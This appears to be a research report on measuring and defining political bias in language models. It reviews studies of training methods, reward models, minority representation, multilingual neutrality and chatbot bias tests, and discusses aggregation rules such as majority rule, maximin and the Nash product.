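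After a second round of imitation training, all eleven versions reached a score of 0.5 when the new data contained between 40% and 60% Democratic answers. After DPO on balanced data, however, the models stayed close to their starting scores, and the most partisan ones needed data with a clear majority of answers from the opposing side to reach 0.5.

This follows from the formula for the trained policy. In these experiments, the reference model for DPO is the model as it was before DPO. Balanced comparisons give both answers the same score, so the best policy is the reference model with its lean unchanged. If a model favours one answer by 99 to 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the other answer must win about 61% of the new comparisons to make the odds even.

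Paths that combined DPO and GRPO were the least dependable at restoring balance. When training used imitation, then DPO, then GRPO, no mix restored balance for four of the eleven Llama versions, five of the Qwen versions and eight of the OLMo versions. This path amplified leans the least but was the worst at removing existing ones, so a developer could not rank the methods by a single measure of bias.

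Models that would score as about equally neutral on a survey can also respond differently to pressure. Liu and colleagues told such Llama models to ignore the question and give the opposing party's answer. Models that had been balanced throughout switched on 58% of the questions where they had sided with the party they slightly favoured, compared with only 5% to 7% for models that first learned to favour one party and later became balanced.

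### Which groups reward models match

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Yang (2025) applied the survey test one step earlier in the process, to seven open reward models. Each reward model scored every possible answer to a question, and Yang converted the scores into the probabilities that a preference-matched policy would assign to those answers.

Reward models varied a lot in how closely they matched people overall, with alignment to all respondents ranging from 0.73 to 0.93 on questions from the PRISM conversations. They varied less in which groups they matched best. The models tended to rank groups similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on OpinionQA. They most closely matched people from the American South with less formal education, and were further from some religious groups and people at the political extremes.

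Under a minority-protection standard, a consistent ranking like this is a warning sign, because the same groups would stay at the bottom if developers switched to another reward model. But part of the pattern may come from how scores were converted into probabilities. When a reward model's scores are close together, every answer gets nearly the same probability, which is closer to the views of groups with mixed opinions than to those of groups that mostly agree. The audit is also weak evidence about the policies that developers would train with these reward models, because the usual weak penalty would make those policies far more lopsided. Yang collected most of the data in 2024, so newer reward models may behave differently.

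Yang also tested whether a prompt could make a reward model judge on a particular group's behalf, for example by asking it to answer as a woman would. The effects were small, and most reward models matched the group better without the prompt. Developers probably can't personalise rewards just by describing the user.

In the same audit, UltraRM was among the most accurate models on BBQ, the set of questions that invite stereotypes. But on StereoSet, where a model chooses the best continuation of a sentence about a person, it preferred the stereotyped option for every demographic group. These results are compatible. Every BBQ question has a correct answer, even if it is only that there isn't enough information, so a capable reward model can do well through good reading comprehension. StereoSet's stereotyped and anti-stereotyped continuations both make sense, so the choice between them depends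 more on the model's leanings.

### Whether minority views survive

Survey tests show which groups a model resembles, but not whether it drops a minority's view when it combines many people's opinions in one text. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tests this by having 18 language models summarise public comments. The researchers collected 1,000 opinions from people in the United States on a question about tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives. Participants also said whether they thought their opinion differed from most people's. A judge model, trained on 3,600 human assessments, then scored how well each summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1.

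All 18 models represented the self-described minority less well. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The researchers also used a computer to identify a second kind of minority, made up of people whose reasoning was unusual even among those on the same side or topic. Their average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. Randomly chosen groups of the same size had gaps of no more than 0.002, so group size alone doesn't explain the result.

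People who felt that they were in a minority rarely wrote unusual comments. They often wrote something fairly common but uncertain, such as that more data was needed on tariffs. One person who did write an unusual comment praised tariffs for restarting conversations about race, and didn't think of this as a minority opinion. Improving summaries for one of these groups might therefore do nothing for the other.

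The gap is more serious under some definitions than others. A short summary that gives each view space in proportion to its support will give rare views less space, so it should show some gap. The same gap is a fault under a standard of full coverage or protection for minorities. The judge model's scores also had a correlation of only about 0.48 with people's. That is much better than the 0.20 for the best general-purpose model, but the judge itself may still undervalue vague or unusual comments.

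Minority judgments can also disappear before training starts. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate 1,761 answers to prompts involving gender. About three people rated each answer, and they disagreed in 85% of cases. Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train seven open models on the toxicity ratings, with five ways of handling disagreement. The table gives the change in toxicity compared with the models before DPO.

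| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| The average rating | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| The first rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that suppressing it weakens training. But averaging the ratings did almost as well as keeping them all, even though an average discards who disagreed with whom. An average still reflects one rater finding an answer much worse than another did, which a majority vote discards. Training only on unanimous ratings did poorly, but that may reflect a shortage of data, since it leaves only about 15% of the answers.

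These figures measure toxicity, as scored by GPT-4o-mini, not whether a model represents its raters, and a less toxic model is not necessarily a more proportional one. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did, so a model that gave men's ratings their full weight might be more toxic. Models trained on women's ratings did score 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. The gap between keeping every rating and taking a majority vote was more than twice as large, at 0.084, so here the method of combining ratings mattered more than whether men or women supplied them.

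When Ali and colleagues trained models for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by 0.020. This also supports the idea that models simply learn less from the same data with GRPO than with DPO.

### Neutral answers in 16 languages

Tests of even treatment usually use longer texts, mostly in English. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics, collecting about 74,000 passages. For each combination of model, language and topic, the model wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten meant to be neutral. A simple classifier learned to separate the model's own arguments for and against the position, then placed the neutral passages between them. Amayuelas and colleagues call the average placement of the neutral passages the neutral point.

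Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in the neutral point, topic for 26% and the choice of model for 12%. No language leaned the same way on every topic. Two languages that were far apart on one topic could be close together or in the reverse order on another.

However, systematic variation was only 12% of the total. The other 88% was variation among the ten neutral passages within each combination, each from a different prompt, so one neutral answer is a poor guide to a model's position. Translation may also explain part of the language effect, because every model received the same translated phrases. Swapping one word in a prompt for a near-synonym moved the neutral point by 0.163 on average, compared with 0.284 for changing the language and 0.085 for changing the model.

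The neutral point can't show whether a model argues both sides equally well, because the model's own passages set both ends of the scale. A model could write a strong case for immigration and a weak one against it, and its neutral passages could still fall exactly halfway between them. To detect this, Amayuelas and colleagues also used a version of Anthropic's paired test on 12,318 pairs of passages. A grader model judged 14.5% of the pairs uneven. On gender, immigration and climate change, 60% to 75% of pairs were even, compared with more than 82% on every other topic, and all 11 models did worst on these three topics.

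When the help was uneven, it favoured the supporting side 11.5 times as often as the opposing side. The supporting side favours environmental policies on climate change but security measures on crime, so this ratio doesn't simply measure a left-wing lean. The overall share of even pairs is also uncertain, because three graders from different companies put it between 85.9% and 97.2%, and nobody checked their grades against human ratings of the same pairs. The graders did agree on which topics were worst and which side gained.

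### Opposite verdicts on the same models

Political tests published in 2026 gave different results for well-known chatbots. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a test conducted before Sweden's parliamentary election. Six models produced about 148,000 texts on 107 issues, in response to 77 kinds of writing task, from analyses to social media posts. The researchers classified each text as for, against or neutral on the issue and compared the results with the parties' positions. The models favoured no single party and were usually near the middle of Swedish politics. GPT stood out for writing mostly neutral texts, and Grok differed from the other models on migration, crime and gender.

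In June, the Washington Post had found nearly the opposite about GPT. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, asked the models more than two dozen questions, using a test developed by researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford. The model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments on nearly every question, and only right-leaning arguments on one. Gemini presented both sides in more than 90% of its answers. Grok used left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones.

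Researchers asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news and found that Grok's biased answers mostly tilted right, while those of the other three tilted left, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). The next table compares these results with two from earlier in this report, though the model versions differ from row to row.

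| Test | What it measures | GPT | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chalmers University of Technology | Stance of texts on Swedish issues | Mostly neutral | Unlike the others on migration, crime and gender |
| Schaul | Whose arguments appear in an answer | Almost only left-leaning | More left-leaning than right-leaning |
| The Star | Direction of biased answers about news | Left | Mostly right |
| PARETO | Approval from each side | Higher among liberals | Nearly equal |
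| Anthropic's 2025 test | Equal help for mirror-image requests | 89% | 96% |

Several differences in design could explain these results without contradiction. The Post limited answers to 30 words, according to AInauten's summary of the test, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* That leaves little room for two sides, so a model that would present both in a full-length answer may give only the argument it ranks first. The limit can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini included both sides.

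The political middle also differs between countries. Publicly funded healthcare divides American parties more than Swedish ones, so the same answer could be centrist in Sweden and left-leaning in the United States. A model can also be centrist on average even if none of its answers is balanced, because left-leaning answers on some issues can cancel out right-leaning answers on others, as in the PARETO averages.

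Grok's rows reflect the difference between equal help and balanced content. Anthropic's test measures the first and the Post's measures the second.

These tests all measure how a model treats the public as a whole. A Dutch test of chatbots as voting aids comes closer to measuring whether a model fits the individual user. The testers gave the chatbots voters' political positions and asked which party suited them. University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) reports that the same two parties came first in more than 56% of cases, and in over 80% for one chatbot. Several other parties hardly ever appeared, even for voters whose positions matched theirs perfectly, so the result can't be fully explained by most voters being closest to the top two parties.

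### Where a lean comes from

None of the tests of commercial models can show what caused a lean. Companies seldom publish who their raters were, what mix of opinions the training data contained or the order in which they applied their training methods. Moa Johansson, one of the Chalmers researchers, connects Grok's results with Elon Musk's statements that he wants the model to be closer to his own views. This is plausible, but the texts can't show whether anyone intended a lean.

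The pattern across languages suggests that some causes are shared across models. Amayuelas and colleagues used the average of ten models to predict how the eleventh would vary by language and topic, with a correlation of 0.61. The models came from nine developers in five countries, so one company's raters can't explain the similarity. It could come from common training text or from the translated prompts that all 11 models received.

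A model can also pick up a lean from another model. Developers often train a small model on the answers of a larger one, called the teacher, in a practice known as distillation. Liu and colleagues had pairs of Llama models with opposite leans answer 5,000 questions from each of three data sets, which covered general knowledge, common-sense puzzles and school mathematics, and then trained three smaller models on the answers. In every case, models trained on opposite teachers' answers leaned in correspondingly different directions on opinion questions, including questions that were not in the teachers' own training. A developer could therefore pass on a lean even after screening the data and finding no political content.

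## What evidence would favour one definition over another

Tests can show how closely a model fits each definition. Which definition a developer should aim for is a separate question, but it depends partly on facts about people that researchers can check. For example, majority rule is easier to defend if different people are in the minority on different issues, and a balanced answer is easier to defend if most people on each side would accept it.

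### Is disagreement error or a difference in values?

If raters disagree because some of them make mistakes, Condorcet's jury theorem supports following the majority. It concerns people voting on a question that has a right answer. Each person is right with the same probability, which is above one half, and one person's errors don't depend on another's. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. With three voters, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are. If each is right with probability $p$, the chance of this is

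$$p^3+3p^2(1-p)$$

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates that raters in MultiPref, a set of human comparisons of model answers, have an average reliability of 0.646. If that is the probability of being right, the theorem gives these results:

| Number of raters | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65% |
| 3 | 71% |
| 11 | 84% |
| 25 | 93% |
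| 101 | over 99% |

Shared errors weaken the result. Suppose each rater is right 70% of the time on four questions in five, but only 40% of the time on the fifth, where a confident tone misleads people. Each rater's average accuracy is still 64%, but on the misleading questions, the majority is more likely to be wrong as the group grows. Adding more raters therefore raises the majority's overall accuracy to only about 80%.

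The reliability estimate is also based on the assumption that disagreement is error. It is calculated from the raters' choices, with no outside record of the right answers, so a rater with settled but unusual tastes would probably look unreliable. Gârbacea instead assumes that disagreement mostly reflects real diversity.

Asking the same people twice helps to separate accidental errors from real differences in preference. Suppose raters have settled preferences but accidentally pick the answer they like less 20% of the time. A rater then makes the same choice twice with probability $0.8^2+0.2^2$, or 68%, and two raters who prefer the same answer also agree 68% of the time. If the population's preferences are split 60–40, two randomly chosen raters agree only about 51% of the time. So if people agree with each other much less often than with themselves, they probably want different things.

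*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) happened to find the same figure, 68%, when ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days, though with so few comparisons the standard error is about five percentage points. OpenAI's raters for InstructGPT agreed with each other about 73% of the time, but on different tasks, so little can be learned from comparing the two figures. A proper test would measure how often the same people agree with themselves and with each other on the same prompts.

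Three raters per item are too few to tell real disagreement from error without repeat ratings. If all raters have the same preference but each makes a mistake 20% of the time, 48% of items will still show a 2–1 split. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its study of hate-speech labels, where a 2–1 split could just mean that one person misread the post.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest further checks, such as rewording a prompt, changing the order of the answers and asking about related cases. In one data set, a rater gave the same exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which a rater had given identical content very different scores. They judged that the rater had no real preference in 57% of them and had made up a preference on the spot in another 32%. They chose these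 cases for their inconsistency, so the percentages don't describe raters' judgments in general.

Even perfectly consistent raters may interpret the same word differently, with one taking "helpful" to mean informative and another comforting. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed 1,500 people's written instructions for an ideal AI system. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, but some people meant answers with sources, some meant expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views included. If raters disagree because they read the instructions differently, a developer should clarify the instructions before choosing an aggregation rule.

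When disagreement is stable, the jury theorem no longer supports majority rule. Many prompts probably involve both error and real disagreement, so a developer may need to treat "which answer is correct?" and "which answer do you want?" as separate questions.

### Are the same people outvoted every time?

Finding out whether the same people lose on prompt after prompt requires data in which several people judge each prompt and each person judges many prompts. Two public data sets nearly meet this requirement.

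The first data set is PRISM. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes 8,011 conversations between people and 21 language models. Participants chose their own topics, though the researchers asked for some conversations about personal values and some about controversial subjects. Participants rated the answers on a slider, and each person's ratings come with a detailed profile of that person. The second data set is Community Alignment, presented in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), for which people chose the best of four answers.

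| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Countries | 75 | 5 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |

PRISM can show whether a model chosen by one group suits another. Kirk and colleagues simulated this by letting random groups of US participants pick the model they rated highest on average. Models chosen by 100 white participants suited the whole US sample at least as well as models chosen by a representative 100, but they suited non-white participants less well. PRISM can't show how often a person is outvoted, because no two people in it rate the same item, as *Whose Gold?* (2026) points out.

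Community Alignment allows a more direct test. For each prompt, a researcher could find the majority choice among the other raters and check whether a given rater agreed with it. Suppose every prompt offers two answers and splits people 60–40. If opinions on different prompts are unrelated, each person will agree with the majority about 60% of the time. If the same 40% of people are in the minority on every prompt, they will almost never agree with it. Careless raters would agree with it about half the time, so anyone well below half probably has consistently unusual preferences.

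This test would be rough because the median rater had 26 conversations, and only the first prompt in each could be shared with other raters. A percentage based on 26 votes would have a standard deviation of about ten points from chance alone. Ten raters are also too few to identify the majority view reliably. In a population split 60–40, ten random people would put the wrong side ahead 17% of the time and tie 20% of the time.

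Wojtowicz and colleagues found that standard training on language-model data from Community Alignment left some people worse off than random choice would have. They found that the raters in this data often wanted opposite things, whereas people judging kidney allocation and food donations mostly differed in how strongly they felt. Repeated losses are therefore a greater danger with language models than in those two tasks.

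That finding may not carry over to politics, because Community Alignment has no political prompts, according to Stray and colleagues. If the same people also lose on political questions, a developer has a strong reason to add a floor or give answers in proportion. If they lose mainly on style, personalisation would solve the problem more easily.

### How much do people care?

Majority rule between two answers gives the highest average satisfaction if both sides care equally. In a 55–45 split, this is no longer true once the minority cares roughly 1.22 times as much as the majority, because $45\times1.22$ is about 55. With a 74% majority, the minority would have to care roughly 2.8 times as much.

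Narrow majorities may be common. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) asked people to choose between competing values, such as honesty and equity, in ten scenarios. In seven of them, leading models usually sided with the human majority, which ranged from 52% to 74%. The models' majorities in those seven scenarios ranged from 87% to 99%, which is consistent with amplification. Where the human majority was near 52%, a modest difference in how much people care could reverse the verdict.

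The simplest way to measure how strongly people prefer an answer is to ask them. PRISM uses a slider that records a score from 1 to 100, which gives more information than a choice between two answers. Kirk and colleagues caution that these scores are noisier than choices and harder to compare between people. For example, one person may give 90 to any acceptable answer, while another gives it only to an exceptional one.

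The stated strength of a preference seems to carry some information. In the small repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people chose the same side again in 17 of the 29 cases (59%) where they had first preferred an answer slightly, and in 34 of the other 46 (74%). *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a larger test of whether some raters' strong preferences predict which answer another rater will choose. According to the paper, even a positive result could not distinguish a large difference in satisfaction from a small one that raters judge very reliably.

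*The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* found that people took longer to respond when their answers were inconsistent, as we would expect if they were nearly indifferent between the options. But people may also hesitate because both options matter a great deal to them.

A better measure would require people to give up influence on some prompts to gain more on others. Researchers could give each person 100 points to divide among 50 prompts, with more points giving more influence. Someone who put 20 points on a question about disability benefits and none on questions of tone would show which mattered more to them. This still assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake overall. Asking people to pay would avoid that assumption but give richer people more influence.

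For serious harms, where rough comparisons can be enough, researchers could instead look at consequences, such as whether students who used an assistant applied for grants they were entitled to.

### Is there usually an answer that most people accept?

If one answer is acceptable to nearly everyone, the choice of rule matters less. Maximin and maximum equal approval will usually select that answer, and even majority rule may do little harm if the losing side finds the result acceptable.

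Asking people to pick a single favourite can hide such an answer. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) let participants select more than one and found that, for 79% of prompts, at least two answers met its threshold for majority support. This result is encouraging but comes from only 321 sets of choices. An answer can also have majority support without having support from every side. In the example of the hundred raters, 55 people support answer A even if the other 45 find it unacceptable.

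The PARETO results are better evidence for political questions, because they count each side's approval separately, and balanced answers did well with both sides on average. But people can only approve of an answer if somebody writes it, and language models often leave out entire kinds of answers.

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and tested 21 models on the same everyday prompts. Nearly all the models' English answers leaned towards secular values and individual self-expression, and they matched only 41% of participants' preferences. In sets of four answers sampled from one model in the usual way, at least one answer reflected traditional values only 15% of the time. This rose to 60% when the prompt asked for four answers with diverse values.

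Participants' preferences clustered around balanced answers when averaged over many prompts, but this doesn't prove that most people like balance. Someone who chose a religious answer to half the prompts and a secular one to the rest would have the same average as someone who always chose the balanced answer.

For some features, there may be no compromise that both sides would accept. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that some people want a model to seem human and others object, and that people are also divided about safety restrictions. But many participants distinguished between what a model should do by default and what it should do on request. A model that sounds plain unless the user asks for warmth might satisfy both groups, though comparing single answers would not show this.

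A study should measure how often acceptable compromises exist by asking people to accept or reject each answer and reporting the results separately for each side. If most contested prompts have an answer that, say, 70% of each side accepts, maximum equal approval is attractive. If few do, a single answer will leave many people dissatisfied, and the case for proportional answers or personalisation is stronger.

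### What do people choose when they don't know their own position?

Rawls predicted that people who didn't know their place in society would prioritise the worst-off. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested this in five online studies with 2,508 participants. Each played a tree-harvesting game in a group of four, with an AI assistant that could help some of the players. The other three players were computer programs, although in most of the studies participants believed they were human. Some players had fields full of trees and others had very few trees.

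Participants chose whether the assistant would help the players who were worst off or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those with the best fields. Only some participants knew their own field before choosing.

Not knowing their own position in the group made people more likely to help the worst-off in four of the five studies. In the second study, with 890 participants, not knowing multiplied the odds of that choice by 2.6, which would raise a 50% rate to 72%. The odds ratios in the other three studies that found an effect were 9.3, 2.2 and 4.5. The fifth study replaced the descriptions of the principles with "Principle A" and "Principle B" and found no significant effect, so the wording seems to matter.

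Weidinger and colleagues then gave participants a new field and asked them to choose again. In the second study, some people who had chosen to prioritise the worst-off would now have gained by switching. Among them, 66% of those who had first chosen without knowing their field kept to their principle, compared with 30% of those who had known it.

People's explanations suggest that they were thinking about fairness more than risk. In the first study, mentions of fairness explained 51% of the variation in the choices people made without knowing their field, while attitudes to risk explained 6.5%. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people who have just chosen to help the worst-off will naturally call that choice fair.

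The studies support giving the worst-off some priority, but not maximin specifically. Participants had only two options, and neither was majority rule, proportional answers or a guaranteed minimum. Weidinger and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Frohlich and colleagues in which people favoured maximising the total while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. The studies also measured benefit in trees, which are easier to count than satisfaction with an essay on abortion.

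A study of compromises points to another rule, which is to choose the proposal with the highest product of the groups' benefits. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked people in the United States which of three proposals affecting three equal groups was the best compromise. One proposal might cut the cost of a medical visit by \$1 for one group and \$101 for each of the others, while another cut it by \$51 for everyone. The first has the higher total, \$203 against \$153, but the second has the higher product, because $51^3$ is much larger than $1\times101\times101$.

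When the rules disagreed, people chose the proposal with the highest product in 116 of 216 answers, compared with 37 for the highest total. Charts raised the first figure to between 145 and 165. Moore and colleagues report a similar preference for the highest product over maximin. The wording of the question may have encouraged this choice, since "best compromise" suggests that every group should get something.

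With groups of different sizes, this rule, called the Nash product, chooses the policy that maximises

$$\prod_g u_g^{\,s_g}$$

where $u_g$ is group $g$'s satisfaction and $s_g$ is its share of the population. (It is unrelated to Nash learning.) For the hundred raters, it always gives C if a second choice is worth 0.6. If a second choice is worth only 0.1, it gives A 53% of the time, B 25% and C 22%, which is almost the proportional lottery. So it uses a good compromise where one exists and otherwise divides the answers roughly by support.

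The Nash product also avoids part of the problem of comparing satisfaction. Doubling one group's scores multiplies the product for every policy by the same factor, so the best policy stays the same. The developer still has to decide what counts as zero for each group.

These experiments show what people find fair in simple cases with known outcomes. A rule isn't fair just because most participants prefer it, since choosing a rule that way assumes that the majority should decide.

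### A study that would compare the rules

Most of these questions could be studied together. Researchers could recruit a representative sample of 2,000 people from one country and write 200 prompts. Half would concern contested issues, a quarter would concern style, and a quarter would have known right answers. Each prompt would come with five answers. If the prompt has sides, these would include one answer for each side and a balanced one.

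Each person would rank the answers to 50 prompts, so 500 people would judge each prompt. The standard error on a 50% share would then be about two percentage points. Participants would also mark which answers they could accept, say how much the question mattered to them and state their own position. Two weeks later, they would repeat ten prompts. At three minutes per prompt, the study would take 6,000 hours of participants' time and cost about \$170,000 to \$540,000 at the hourly rates paid for Community Alignment.

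The researchers would then train one model per rule, starting from the same reference model and using the same data, and keep 50 prompts for testing. The rules would be majority rule, proportional answers, maximin, maximum equal approval and personalisation, with standard training for comparison. New participants would judge many answers from each model, because a single answer can't show whether a model is proportional.

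| Measure | How to calculate it | Common policy that should do best |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | How often people prefer the model's answer to the reference model's | Majority rule |
| Proportionality | The lowest ratio between an answer's frequency and the share of people who rank it first | Proportional answers |
| Worst-group satisfaction | The average satisfaction of the group that does worst | Maximin |
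| Approval by side | Each side's average approval, and the gap between them | Maximum equal approval |

Each rule should do best on its own measure, so finding that it does would mainly confirm that the training worked. How much each rule lowers scores on the other measures would be more informative. If maximin doubled the worst-off group's satisfaction and lowered the win rate by two percentage points, majority rule would look hard to defend, but maximin would look hard to defend if it lowered the win rate by 20 points and barely helped anyone. The personalised model might beat all the others on prompts about style, but the comparison should also include prompts where everyone must receive the same text.

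The researchers should define the groups in advance and report results for groups based on opinions, demographics and past choices, because the maximin result can change with the grouping. They should also report results for each prompt, because an overall ranking could hide the disagreement the study is meant to examine. *Whose Gold?* found that two pools of raters often disagreed about individual items but ranked six models in the same order.

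Finally, new participants could see how each model treated every group, then choose a model before learning which group they belonged to. This would extend Weidinger and colleagues' experiment to real answers and more than two rules. Asking participants again once they knew their group and what they stood to lose would show which choices they still supported.

### What no study can settle

Even complete data on people's preferences don't determine how to combine them. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) makes this point about systems that recommend one option to a group. Suppose three friends rate one film 10, 8 and 2 and another 6, 6 and 6. The first has the higher total, 20 against 18, but the second is better for the least satisfied person. Asking the friends to rate the films more carefully wouldn't show whether the total or the lowest rating matters more. The paper therefore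 separates applying a rule correctly from having the authority to choose it.

The definitions of an unbiased model differ over which kind of equality matters, and evidence can't settle that. A study could establish that 45 people lose on every prompt and exactly how much they mind. A defender of majority rule could accept those facts and still hold that each person is entitled only to an equal vote, while a defender of maximin could hold that each group is entitled to equal concern. Evidence can still show what people would lose under either view, which may change some minds.

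We also can't use data alone to decide whose preferences a model should reflect. If 70% of a model's users want one answer and 70% of the country's citizens want another, more interviews will make both percentages more precise, but the developer will still have to choose between the two groups. Some of the people the model's answers affect, such as young children, could never take part in the survey.
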